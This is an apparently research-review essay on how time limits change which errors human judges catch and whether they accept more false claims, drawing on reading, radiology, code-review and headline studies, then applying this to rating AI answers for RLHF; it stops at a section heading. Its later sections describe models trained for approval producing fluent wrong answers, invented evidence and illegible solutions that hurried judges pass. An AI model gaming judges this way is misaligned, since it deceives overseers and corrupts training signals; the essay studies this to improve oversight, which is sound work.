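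Comparisons can mislead when differences in time only look random. Margolis and Feinberg's book describes an example from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test whose computer chose each question according to earlier answers. Among students with identical estimated ability after 29 of the 35 questions in the analytical section, those with more time left finished with 664 points on average and those with less time finished with 639. This 25-point gap isn't a reliable measure of the benefit of extra time, because the students with less time had scored 41 points higher on the separate verbal section, which time on the analytical section couldn't have affected. The computer had probably given students with strong verbal skills more time-consuming questions, so the two groups already differed before time ran short.

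The analysis can also undo the benefit of random assignment. Experimenters should compare judges by the time limit they were given, including judgments not finished in time. If they instead compare judges who used 50 seconds with those who used 20, skill and difficulty distort the result again, as they did within each of De Boeck and colleagues' conditions.

A large experiment on the SAT, a US college admissions test, gave some students fewer questions in the same 30 minutes, with more than 8,000 students taking each version. On the verbal sections, the extra time per question added less than 7 points on a scale from 200 to 800. On one kind of mathematics section, it added 20 to 30 points for moderately strong students but did nothing for the weakest or even lowered their scores, an effect that would be hard to guess from a log of response times. The weakest students used the time to attempt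 hard questions they would otherwise have left blank, and chose tempting wrong answers, which lost marks under the rules of the time.

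## Which errors stop being caught first

A judge whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% under a time limit may be missing slightly more errors of every kind, or may have stopped catching one kind almost entirely. The second case is worse for a developer who trains a model on the verdicts, because the model is then almost never penalized for errors of that kind. Some errors take longer to catch because they require more work from the judge, so as time gets shorter, judges probably stop catching errors in order, starting with the slowest to catch. Experiments on reading, proofreading, skimming and medical scans each test part of that order.

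### Four kinds of error

A glance error, such as a misspelled word or a sentence that stops halfway, is visible as soon as the judge looks at the right spot. A comparison error shows only when the judge compares two parts of the answer, such as a first paragraph that says a company started in 1987 and a last paragraph that says it turned 20 in 1999. A look-up error, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in the report it's attributed to, conflicts with something outside the answer. An omission leaves nothing to look at, so the judge must already know what belongs there or find out. For example, a summary of a drug trial can read well without mentioning the main side effect.

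Suppose a judge checks a 200-word answer against a 4,000-word source and reads 250 words a minute. The judge reads the answer from the top, which takes 48 seconds, and then turns to the source. A judge with only 30 seconds reads 125 words of the answer, and so has a 63% chance of reaching a single glance error. To catch a comparison error, the judge must reach two places in the answer, and the chance of that is about 0.63 × 0.63, or 39%. For a look-up error, suppose the judge knows which claim to check and needs another minute on average to find the passage by random search. An omission leaves no phrase to search for, so the judge has to read the source from the beginning to find it.

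| Kind of error | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance | 31% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Comparison | 10% | 39% | 100% | 100% |
| Look-up | 0% | 0% | 18% | 99% |
| Omission | 0% | 0% | 1% | 26% |

These detection rates are optimistic because they are calculated as if the judge recognises every error on reaching it. Real judges don't know which claim to look up. If an answer contains ten claims and each takes a minute to check, five minutes is enough for about four of them.

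The row an error belongs in can also depend on who is judging. A pharmacist will see a tenfold overdose at a glance, but most people would have to look up the right dose.

### Errors inside a sentence

People notice some errors in a sentence sooner than others. McElree and Griffith (1995) interrupted people with signals to respond while they were deciding whether a sentence was acceptable. They found that people could reject broken grammar a fraction of a second before they could reject a grammatical sentence with an impossible meaning, such as one about people amusing books. This delay hardly matters to a judge with 30 seconds, but it suggests that checking meaning takes more work than checking form.

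Spelling mistakes divide in the same way. A reader can reject "trcak" because no such word exists, but can catch "trial" in place of "trail" only by checking it against the rest of the sentence. Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, argue that the second sort should be harder to catch because the proofreader has to work out what the word means and whether another word would fit better. They tracked people's eyes as they read sentences for understanding and then proofread for one sort of mistake or the other.

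Schotter and colleagues found that rare words slowed people down more when they were proofreading than when they were just reading, whichever mistakes they were looking for. How predictable a word was from its context mattered more than in ordinary reading only when the mistakes were real words. People evidently checked more carefully whether words fit their context only when the task called for it. A judge who expects typos may therefore overlook a wrong word even with plenty of time. The study compared kinds of mistake rather than time limits, so it helps explain why real-word mistakes are harder to catch but doesn't show how quickly hurried readers begin to miss them.

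#### Faster readers go back less

In *Is there a Speed-Accuracy Trade-off in Reading?*, Schwalm (2025) studied what people give up when they read faster by tracking the eyes of 41 native German speakers as they read five-sentence paragraphs. Each paragraph contained a noun that either fitted the event in the previous sentence or was implausible. An implausible noun is a small error that readers can notice by comparing the two sentences. People first read at their own pace, which averaged 245 words a minute. Then a highlight moved down the text line by line, first at the reader's own speed, then 25% faster, then 50% faster.

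| Measure | Own pace | Highlight at own pace | 25% faster | 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words looked at | 75% | 74% | 69% | 63% |
| Length of the first look at a word (milliseconds) | 201 | 214 | 209 | 204 |
| Total time on a word (milliseconds) | 313 | 314 | 281 | 259 |
| Words the eyes went back to | 20% | 19% | 16% | 13% |

Readers' first look at a word took about as long at every speed. They saved time by skipping more words, going back less often, and rereading the implausible words less. Their scores on comprehension questions did not fall significantly, so readers can apparently follow the general meaning while doing less of the checking that would expose a contradiction.

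Readers did not have to report the implausible words, so faster readers may have noticed them and moved on. Each reader answered only four questions at each speed, too few to rule out a modest decline in comprehension. Everyone started at the slowest highlighted speed and worked up to the fastest, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

In a similar experiment, reported in *Testing the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off in Reading*, Schwalm, Radach and Kuperman (2026) found that 46 native English speakers' comprehension held steady until they had to read 405 words a minute. In Schwalm's dissertation, the comprehension of people who read English as a second language fell significantly even when the speed rose only moderately. A time limit that native speakers can handle may therefore be too short for judges working in a second language.

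### Main points, inferences and details

Hurried readers read each sentence differently and skip some sentences completely, so whether they catch an error depends on whether it concerns something they read or can work out. Duggan and Payne gave people too little time to read a whole article, then tested them with 54 statements, half of them false. They made the false statements by changing the meaning of true ones. The statements covered main points, minor details, and conclusions that a reader could draw from the article.

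In each experiment, 32 students had a little over five minutes to skim one article and the same time to read half of another at normal speed. The table averages the three experiments in which that half was a continuous stretch or a set of whole pages.

| What the statement was about | Sensitivity (d′) after skimming | Sensitivity (d′) after reading half | False statements accepted after skimming | False statements accepted after reading half |
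|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main point | 1.43 | 1.13 | 32% | 32% |
| Inference | 1.18 | 1.12 | 35% | 33% |
| Minor detail | 0.75 | 0.84 | 39% | 32% |

Skimmers were best at judging main points and worst at judging details. They accepted 39% of the false details, while people who had read half the article at a normal pace accepted 32%. Skimmers accepted more partly because they remembered details less well and partly because they were more willing to answer "true".

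Under time limits, people kept catching wrong inferences better than we would expect from the four kinds of error. Drawing a conclusion requires combining pieces of information, but people may be able to do this from the general argument without remembering any particular sentence. An answer that gets a source's overall conclusion wrong could therefore be easier to catch than one that gets a single number wrong, although catching the first seems to take more thought.

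#### Does speed hit details hardest?

People remember fewer details than main points even when they read slowly, so the table doesn't show that time pressure harms memory for details more. In Masson's experiments, sensitivity after normal reading was about 2.2 for important statements in stories and 1.8 for unimportant ones, and faster reading lowered both about equally. Carver found similar losses for main ideas and details with 100-word passages, and so did Dyson and Haselgrove when people read 500-word texts at about twice their normal speed.

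Errors in details can be the first to go uncaught even when hurrying reduces sensitivity equally for important and unimportant statements. If hurrying takes 1.5 off both of Masson's scores, sensitivity (d′) falls to 0.7 for important statements and 0.3 for unimportant ones. An unbiased judge who sees equal numbers of true and false statements would then be correct on 64% of the important statements and 56% of the unimportant ones, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, Duggan and Payne point out that equal differences in d′ may not correspond to equal differences in memory, which makes Masson's result hard to interpret.

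#### Errors near the end, and passages that are hard to find again

An error's position can matter as much as its type. The skimmers spent more time on the first pages of an article than on the last, on the first paragraphs of a page than on later ones, and on the first half of a paragraph than on the second. Almost all of them went through the pages in order. A wrong detail at the end of a late paragraph is therefore likely to get the least attention. Duggan and Payne analysed the same eye movements further in *Skim reading by satisficing* and concluded that skimmers could also direct their attention to the most important information.

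After skimming, people also had little idea where they had read something. They saw 12 sentences and had to say which of the 11 pages each came from. They were right about 24% of the time, against 9% for guessing, and their answers were off by more than two pages on average. People who had read half the article did about as badly. This can make comparison errors harder to catch, because a judge who vaguely remembers a conflicting statement may not be able to find it again before time runs out.

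The article's layout also affected skimming. In one experiment, readers had to go back up through a menu to move between topics, and skimming gave them no advantage over reading half the article, even on main points. In another, the researchers added links between pages of the same topic and to the next topic, and the advantage returned. Judges who check an answer against a source with no search box or contents list may likewise lose checking time to navigation.

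### Questions that need a passage from elsewhere

The QuALITY questions are closer to a look-up task, because a judge has 45 seconds to find the evidence for an answer in a long text. If hurried judges make mistakes because they read too little of the text, the questions that Pang and colleagues' careful readers rated as needing more of it should be in the hard half.

The ratings support that only weakly. Hard questions made up 42% of the ratings where readers judged a sentence or two to be enough, 51% where they chose a long paragraph or two, and 54% where they chose a third of the text or more. The true differences are probably larger, because disagreement between readers and chance errors in sorting the questions both make them look smaller.

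The researchers also classified 500 randomly chosen questions by the type of reasoning they require. They worked from the questions and options without reading the full texts. Some questions fell under more than one type. The table shows ten of the 15 types.

| What the question asks for | Questions | Hard for hurried judges |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the phrase | 15 | 20% |
| A person | 28 | 39% |
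| A location | 12 | 42% |
| A reason | 156 | 47% |
| An event | 35 | 49% |
| A description | 166 | 54% |
| An interpretation or symbol | 139 | 55% |
| A method | 44 | 57% |
| A relation between people or things | 19 | 63% |
| What is *not* the case | 19 | 68% |

The order looks sensible, since a judge can often finish a phrase by searching for it, while a relation between two characters may come out gradually over many pages. But most of the differences are small, and the types at the two ends contain few questions. If half of all phrase-finishing questions were really hard, a sample of 15 would be at least as lopsided as this one, in either direction, about 4% of the time. With 15 types, one such result is not very surprising. For the questions about what is not the case, the chance is 17%.

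The full set of 6,737 questions provides a check on the phrase-finishing result. The researchers sorted these questions by question word and put 279 in a leftover group, mostly phrases to finish. Of these, 44% were hard, much closer to half than the 20% in the small sample.

Pang and colleagues found no overall link between question words and difficulty. Questions that began with "where" or "when" were hard 49% of the time, against 51% for the rest, even though their answers might seem easy to find with a keyword search. Questions such as "how many" and "how long" were furthest from an even split, with 60% of them hard. In one of these, the reader may have to follow two characters' whole journey to count the caves they went through before their crash.

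The kind of text mattered more than most of these distinctions. Hurried judges found 55% of the questions about stories hard, 40% of those about articles from the magazine *Slate*, and 26% of those about the other nonfiction. Articles often state their main points outright, while stories leave the reader to work out people's motives. Length may also have contributed, because the researchers had to cut about 40% of the stories to fit a 6,000-word limit.

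Looking things up seems to help less under time pressure outside these texts as well. Allen et al. cite a study of clinical decisions in which the accuracy gained from using a medical search system fell from 32% to 6% as time pressure increased.

#### Noticing what isn't there

The QuALITY questions closest to omissions ask what is not the case. One asks which of four options is not a reason for a narrator's worry about the antichrist. A judge can answer by finding the other three reasons in the text. If a hurried judge has an independent 60% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all three is about 22%. Confirming directly that the fourth is absent would mean reading the whole text.

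The closest evidence from tasks other than reading is Krishna and colleagues' rapid photo experiment, in which workers found 94% of the dogs but only 31% of the photos without one. The two results point the same way, though neither tests omissions in written answers. A judge who knows that a medical reply should contain a warning could look for it as quickly as for any other phrase. A checklist of required contents would let judges check for many omissions this way.

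### Subtle and obvious faults in medical scans

Radiologists face a version of the same problem. Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988), in *Lung lesions*, showed four observers chest X-rays of 40 patients with subtle lung cancers, 40 with obvious ones, and 40 healthy people. They showed the images for a quarter of a second, one second, four seconds, or as long as the observer wanted. The table gives the share of cancers that observers would detect if they also wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy people, with the matching sensitivity in brackets.

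| Kind of cancer | A quarter of a second | Unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 70% (d′ = 1.37) | 98% (d′ = 2.90) |
| Subtle | 30% (d′ = 0.32) | 74% (d′ = 1.48) |

Whether the short viewing time hurt detection of subtle or obvious cancers more depends on the scale. The detection rate fell by 44 percentage points for subtle cancers and 28 for obvious ones, but d′ fell by about 1.2 for subtle cancers and 1.5 for obvious ones. To decide which errors stop being caught first, it is therefore more useful to ask which ones judges can hardly detect at a given time limit than to compare the sizes of the losses. In a quarter of a second, observers flagged 30% of the subtle cancers and 20% of the healthy people, so they could barely tell the two apart, but they still caught most of the obvious cancers.

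The search model doesn't explain well how the observers found 70% of the obvious cancers in a quarter of a second, which is enough time for only about one glance. Radiologists seem to get a quick overall impression by comparing the image with what a normal chest looks like. To test this, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1993), in *Chest “gestalt” and detectability of lung lesions*, showed three readers 60 chest X-rays both upright and turned on their side or upside down. Turning an image removes no information, but the readers detected fewer cancers of both kinds, whether they had little time or a lot.

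Readers who could look for as long as they wanted stopped after about four seconds on average, and they took hardly any longer when the image was turned. Unlimited time didn't make them search thoroughly. That may be one reason the observers in the 1988 experiment missed a quarter of the subtle cancers even without a time limit.

Another likely reason people miss a cancer is that they fail to recognise it. *Detection or decision errors?* reports that eye recordings showed people searching X-rays for early lung cancers had looked directly at most of the nodules. How much a nodule stood out physically was also a poor predictor of how well people detected it. If a judge looks at an error and accepts it, more time will help only if the judge uses it to reconsider.

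#### CT scans at double speed

*Computed tomographic colonography* describes rapid reading as possibly causing little harm with single images but commonly causing harm with complex scans. This fits the search model, because a CT scan has many images where a chest X-ray has one, and a reader with more places to look is more likely to run out of time before reaching the fault.

*The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) reports an experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues on reading abdominal CT scans. Five radiologists each read 12 scans at their normal speed, about ten minutes a scan on average, and another 12 of similar difficulty in half the time. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans (10%) to 16 in 60 (27%). The increase was statistically significant, but its size is a rough estimate because there were only five radiologists, and two of them made more mistakes than the others at both speeds.

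Five of the 16 misses made when radiologists hurried were in the simplest category of scans. Sokolovskaya and colleagues took this as a sign that hurried radiologists miss obvious faults as well as subtle ones, which would count against the idea that people still catch easy errors under a time limit. But the categories describe how complicated the whole scan was, not how visible the fault was, and a simple scan can contain a faint tumour.

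The other 11 misses were in the two most complex categories, where radiologists could compare the scan with an earlier one. Nobody made an error in the second-simplest category. If each category supplied a quarter of the scans, hurried radiologists had major misses in 33% of the simplest scans, none of the second-simplest, and 37% of those in the two most complex categories combined. This uneven pattern suggests the numbers are too small to rank the categories.

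#### Reviewing computer code

Software developers have studied reading speed for decades because missed faults can be expensive. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Reviews at up to 200 lines of code an hour found more than half of the faults. Review speed still mattered after the researchers allowed for differences in developers' ability.

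That makes the evidence stronger than a log of fast and slow reviews, although the developers weren't working under randomly assigned limits. The result also covers only the total number of faults. Code would be a good place to test the order in which errors stop being caught, since it contains clear examples of all four kinds, such as a misspelled name, two functions that use different units, a call that conflicts with another program's documentation, and a missing check for an empty file.

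### From these experiments to AI-written answers

The evidence for this order is strongest for the errors that are easiest to catch. Hurried people can still find a quotation by keyword search, and they can often spot an obvious lump at a glance. The evidence for putting omissions last is much weaker, and none of these experiments varied the time limit for all four kinds of error in the same material. The skimming results also suggest that a mistake about a main point can survive hurried reading better than the number of steps needed to catch it would imply.

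None of these experiments used answers written by AI, which contain a different mix of errors. Chatbots seldom misspell words or leave sentences unfinished, which are the errors hurried judges catch best. Models trained to win approval may instead produce invented evidence and subtle fallacies, which take much longer to check.

The mix of error types can change the detection rate a great deal. Suppose the errors in a set of human answers are 50% glance errors, 20% comparison errors, 20% look-up errors and 10% omissions, and the shares in a set of AI answers are 5%, 30%, 40% and 25%, in the same order. These shares are invented, and the detection rates come from the first table.

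| Time limit | Errors caught in human answers | Errors caught in AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 39% | 15% |
| 60 seconds | 74% | 43% |
| 5 minutes | 92% | 81% |

A developer who chose a 60-second limit after testing judges on human writing would expect them to catch three quarters of the errors. The judges would miss more than half of the errors in the AI answers, even though they were working as well as before.

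Researchers could measure the real rates by planting one error of a known kind in each of a set of correct AI answers and giving them to judges under randomly assigned time limits, along with unaltered answers to measure false rejections. They would first have to check the answers carefully, because AI answers may contain errors that nobody planted, like those behind most of the apparent false alarms in *Eval-Pair Matrix*.

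The main obstacle is the number of judgments an experiment would need. If going from one limit to another lowered the detection of omissions by 10 percentage points more than the detection of glance errors, an experiment would need roughly 780 judgments for each combination of error and limit to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Four kinds of error and four limits would take about 12,500 judgments, not counting the unaltered answers. At QuALITY's price of 33 cents for a 45-second judgment, that comes to about $4,100, and longer limits would cost more.

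## Whether hurried judges accept more false claims

A judge who runs out of time before checking an answer still has to give a verdict. Some judges may approve whatever they haven't checked, so a time limit makes them accept more wrong answers but not reject more correct ones. Others may become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and make more mistakes of both kinds. Suppose a judge with ample time approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. When hurried, a judge who approves by default might approve 90% and 40%, while one who has become worse at telling them apart might approve 80% and 30%. If half the answers are correct, accuracy is 75% in both cases, so the verdicts on correct answers are the best evidence of which effect occurred.

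### Believing first and checking afterwards

Spinoza thought that understanding a statement means accepting it, and that rejecting it takes further effort. Descartes thought that people can understand a statement first and decide later whether to accept it. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested these views experimentally. If Spinoza was right, interrupting people's thinking should leave them believing false statements without weakening their belief in true ones.

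Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, ran three experiments on whether distraction or time pressure makes people more likely to believe false statements. In two of them, people recommended a sentence for a criminal defendant after reading reports that included some false statements, labelled as false. Some readers also had to look for the number 5 in strings of digits that crawled past. According to an essay on the website Read the Sequences, distracted readers recommended 5.83 years on average when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse, while readers who could concentrate recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years. In the third experiment, people read false information about a college student, and time pressure had a similar effect on how much they liked the student.

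Labels told these readers which statements were false, so unlike judges, they only had to notice each label, remember it and allow for it. A distracted reader who missed a label would have to guess, and most people expect most of what they read in a report to be true.

Guessing can produce the same pattern of errors as automatic belief. Suppose people remember whether a statement was labeled true or false for 60% of statements, and guess "true" 70% of the time for the rest. They will call 28% of the false statements true and 12% of the true ones false. If distraction halves their memory for both kinds of label, these figures become 49% and 21%. Mistaken belief rises by 21 points and mistaken disbelief by 9, although people forgot both kinds of label equally often.

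Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They showed 208 people 60 invented product claims, 48 of which carried a badge saying "true" or "false". Three quarters of the badges said "true" for one group and "false" for the other. People remembered the two kinds of badge about equally well, 62% against 66% in the mostly-true group and 61% against 57% in the mostly-false group. But when they recognised a claim and had to guess which badge it had carried, the mostly-true group guessed "true" 66% of the time and the other group 26%. Nobody was hurried or distracted, so the experiment provides little evidence about time pressure itself, but it shows that people's expectations can easily make them lean towards "true".

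Other critics found conditions in which the effect disappears or reverses:

- Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, objected that people in these experiments could answer only "true" or "false", which forces anyone who is still undecided to pick a side. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, argued that the lean under distraction is a guess of this sort.
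- Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated one of Gilbert's earlier experiments with claims about the real world. People mistook false claims for true ones more often than the reverse if the claims were plausible, and did the opposite if they were implausible.
- Background knowledge protects people too. According to the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false*, people quickly recognise "soft soap is edible" as false even when distracted.

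*Belief*, a recent philosophical defence of the belief-first account, points out that people who accept information while distracted go on to reason from it, as Gilbert's readers did when they chose a prison sentence. That is a fair reply to the view that the errors are only slips in a memory test, although people can also act on a guess. The experiments on plausibility are harder to answer, because if understanding always brought belief, hurried or distracted people should lean towards accepting implausible claims as well.

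### Quick verdicts on news headlines

Experiments with news headlines come closer to a judge's work, because nobody tells people which headlines are false. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, showed each person 16 political headlines from social media, half of them false, and asked whether each accurately described a real event. People in the main condition had seven seconds, about the average reading time, and had to remember a pattern of five dots while they decided. They then judged the same headline again with no time limit and no dots to remember. Another group judged each headline once, at their own pace. The experiment had 1,012 participants.

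When people answered a second time without hurrying, they were less likely to accept false headlines and about as likely to accept true ones. Bago and colleagues' regression implies that the odds of calling a false headline accurate fell by about a third between the quick answer and the slow one, while the odds for a true headline fell by about 2%. If 30% of people accepted a particular false headline in their quick answers, about 23% would accept it in their slow ones.

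The belief-first account predicts this result, but the comparison with the separate unhurried group fits it less well. Hurried people again accepted more false headlines, and they also rejected more of the true headlines that went against their politics. Bago and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Another version of the experiment used politically neutral headlines and 623 people. Those who first answered quickly were still slightly worse at telling true from false on their second try than people who were never hurried. Letting people revise a rushed answer may therefore reverse only part of the loss in accuracy.

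In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) removed the memory task and measured sensitivity and response bias separately. Their 760 participants each judged 16 true and 16 false headlines and earned five pence for every correct judgment. Half had six seconds per headline and the rest had no time limit. Accuracy was 69.6% with the limit and 72.7% without it.

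Sensitivity, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, fell from 1.44 to 1.17 under the time limit. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, by 0.39 without the limit and 0.34 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. Sultan and colleagues concluded that time pressure makes people worse at judging headlines but not more gullible.

Their estimates can be converted into error rates for a typical person and a typical headline. The table shows headlines that people said they had seen or heard about before separately from those they hadn't.

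| | No limit | Six seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar false headlines accepted | 13% | 18% |
| Unfamiliar true headlines rejected | 37% | 40% |
| Familiar false headlines accepted | 72% | 70% |
| Familiar true headlines rejected | 5% | 7% |

Familiarity matters far more than hurry. People accepted most of the false headlines they thought they recognised, however long they had to decide. But they reported familiarity after giving their verdict, so part of this link may exist because calling a headline true made them more likely to say they recognised it.

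#### How far the two studies disagree

Bago and colleagues found that hurry mainly affected false headlines, while Sultan and colleagues found no change in bias, but these results are closer than they sound. If hurry raises acceptance of false headlines and leaves true ones alone, the formulas for d′ and c imply that bias shifts towards acceptance by half as much as sensitivity falls. Sensitivity fell by 0.26 in Sultan and colleagues' experiment, so a change confined to false headlines would have shifted bias by 0.13. If hurry had lowered acceptance of true headlines as much as it raised acceptance of false ones, the shift would have been zero. The estimate was 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.13. This is nearer to an equal effect, but the shift expected from a change confined to false headlines is at the edge of the interval.

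The remaining difference could come from the designs. Bago and colleagues combined a deadline with a memory task, while Sultan and colleagues used only a deadline, and a mild one, since people in their pilot study took a median of 6.9 seconds without any limit. The memory task might have produced the extra lean, but there is some evidence against that. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, had 634 people in Chile judge headlines about COVID-19, half of the time while remembering a five-digit number. People accepted 9.2% of the false headlines with the number in mind and 8.4% without, which is not a reliable difference, and neither sensitivity nor bias changed. However, the headlines were easy, which left little room for an effect. People also took longer when they had a number to remember, 8.7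 seconds against 8.0, and may have made up for the distraction with the extra time, which a deadline would have prevented.

Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, studied the question outside the laboratory. For two weeks, 110 people received three fresh news items a day on their phones. The AI model GPT-4 had rewritten a third of the items to contain something false and paraphrased another third without changing the facts. Sometimes the item disappeared after seven seconds, but people always had unlimited time to rate how likely it was to be accurate, from 1 to 5.

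With the reading limit, the average rating of false items rose by 0.22 points, while that of true items fell by 0.06, a drop that could be chance. This resembles Bago and colleagues' result, though this study had no memory task and no deadline for answering. One possible reason is that two thirds of the items were true and people learned after each rating whether the item was true, so someone who hadn't finished reading could reasonably guess that it was true.

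### The verdict a judge falls back on

In the search model of inspection, judges approve an answer unless they find a fault, so running out of time produces only false acceptances. In other tasks, judges must find a supporting passage before approving a claim, so they reject correct claims when they don't find the support in time. If random search takes a minute on average to find the passage, a judge with 30 seconds will miss it 61% of the time, and so reject 61% of correct claims. Under the same limit, a judge looking for equally well-hidden faults would approve 61% of wrong answers.

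Requiring the judge to find support for every claim becomes very strict for long answers. With 60 seconds, the judge has a 63% chance of finding the support for one claim. If an answer makes three claims and the judge has a separate minute for each, the chance of finding support for all three is only 25%, so three quarters of correct answers fail. A project that wants few false acceptances can choose this rule, but it will have to recheck many correct answers.

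Some experiments on quick judgments fit this picture and others don't. Krishna's workers had to press a key when they saw a dog, and when rushed they pressed it too seldom. Rahbariasl's judges also had to look for something, in their case a sign that an article was on topic, but they accepted more irrelevant articles with 15 seconds than with 60. Perhaps a promising word is easy to spot, and it takes more reading to discover that the article is about something else.

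What a judge expects also matters, because it affects which guess is sensible. According to signal detection theory, a judge who wants to give as many correct verdicts as possible should set the bias at

c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

where p is the share of answers that are correct. If half are correct, c is zero. If most are correct, c is negative, which means a lean towards approval. Because d′ is in the denominator, the best lean becomes stronger as the evidence gets weaker. The table assumes that hurry lowers d′ from 2 to 1 and that the judge adjusts perfectly.

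| Share of answers that are correct | Wrong answers approved, ample time | Correct answers rejected, ample time | Wrong answers approved, hurried | Correct answers rejected, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 38% | 3% | 81% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| 80% | 38% | 5% | 81% | 3% |

When 80% of the answers are correct, the hurried judge approves 81% of the wrong ones and is behaving sensibly. The judge's accuracy is 81%, one percentage point better than approving everything unread. The judge doesn't believe answers automatically, and would lean toward rejecting them if most were wrong. Real judges won't adjust this precisely, but the product-claim experiment suggests that their guesses follow the mix of correct and wrong answers they have been led to expect.

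This limits what the headline experiments can show about paid judging. Bago and colleagues and Sultan and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false headlines, so a hurried judge had no reason to favor either verdict. Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that false news is much rarer in ordinary life and that a realistic mix might have produced a different bias. If an employer pays the same for every correct verdict and most of the answers are correct, hurried judges have a reason to approve. Adding known wrong answers to the set, or paying more for catching one, would weaken that reason.

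### Fluent answers from AI models

Answers from a good AI model are mostly correct and almost always well written, and both qualities encourage people to approve them. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, tested whether a model's written reasoning helps people judge its answers. Nineteen undergraduates each judged answers to competition mathematics problems, eight with only the final answer and eight with the reasoning included. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. With about 150 verdicts in each condition, the difference could easily be chance, but the reasoning didn't help much.

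The students had no time limit, and overall accuracy doesn't show whether the reasoning made them more likely to approve answers. Zhu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI model more often, whether or not it was right. This change in bias could grow under a time limit if people read enough of an explanation to be reassured but too little to find the mistake.

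*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern over three rounds in which people evaluated answers from several anonymous chatbots. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues such as fluency and accepted well-formed wrong answers. They also conflated correctness, relevance and other qualities they were supposed to score separately. Having more material to check has much the same effect as having less time to check it, but the researchers didn't set time limits, and the scoring forms changed between rounds. Fatigue or the new forms could account for part of the change in the evaluators' judgments.

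Hurried judges may be more lenient with chatbots than with headlines, because a chatbot's wrong answers usually look just like its right ones. Sultan and colleagues' headlines came with a picture and a named source, which a reader in a hurry could use to dismiss a false one. Suppose that a judge never errs on the answers there is time to check and approves 90% of the others because they read well. If a time limit cuts the share checked from 80% to 40%, the share of wrong answers accepted rises from 18% to 54%, and the share of right answers rejected rises from 2% to 6%. If the judge instead distrusted fluent answers and rejected 90% of the unchecked ones, the same time limit would raise wrong answers accepted from 2% to 6% and right answers rejected from 18% to 54%.

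## Answers trained to win approval from judges with limited time

Developers often use people's judgments of answers to train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. Most of the experiments so far gave people less time to judge the same kind of answers, but two studies of AI models kept the time limit fixed and changed the answers.

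A little arithmetic shows why hurried verdicts could be bad training data. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are correct, and let H and F again be the shares of correct and wrong answers that judges approve. Then

approval rate = pH + (1 − p)F

A model can raise its approval rate by being right more often or by making its wrong answers look better. Turning 10 wrong answers out of 100 into correct ones adds 10 × (H − F) approvals, where H and F are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge approves. For a judge who approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, that is 7 more approvals. If hurry raises the approval of wrong answers to 40%, the same improvement adds only 5. Making every wrong answer 10 percentage points more likely to be approved also adds 5 if half the answers are wrong, so the two changes increase this hurried judge's approvals equally.

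### Forty-five seconds for a maths solution

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that initially wrote clear solutions to grade-school maths problems. They rewarded it only for correct final answers, and it got many more problems right. But it also started solving each problem several ways within one solution, and its solutions grew longer. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

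The researchers collected 15,983 verdicts from 75 contractors, who judged solutions from different stages of training. Judges had 45 seconds to read both the problem and the solution, without paper or a calculator. If time ran out, they were supposed to guess from what they had read. Each judge saw a balance of correct and wrong solutions, so a judge who approved everything would score about 50%. Judges were paid for completing the work and never learned whether a verdict was right.

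The time limit was tight. One sample problem, about the combined weight of five animals and a container, is 57 words long, and its solution is about 200. Reading both at a normal speed takes about a minute.

Judges could reliably tell correct solutions from wrong ones before the training. Afterwards they were slower and, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), made nearly twice as many errors. The drop in accuracy was largest on problems the model could not reliably solve.

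Length alone could account for much of this. Suppose a judge needs 40 seconds on average to find the fault in a 200-word solution. The search model predicts that the judge will find it within 45 seconds 68% of the time. If the solution is twice as long, the mean search time doubles and the predicted detection rate drops to 43%. Giving the judge only 22 seconds with the original solution would lower the rate by about the same amount.

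The choice of problems may have exaggerated the decline. Kirchner and colleagues used only problems that had both correct and wrong solutions among the model's attempts. If they chose the problems separately for each version of the model, a more accurate version would have been left with harder problems, whose solutions are probably also harder to judge. The overall accuracy figures don't show whether judges approved more wrong solutions or rejected more correct ones that they couldn't follow.

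#### Training for solutions that a weaker model can check

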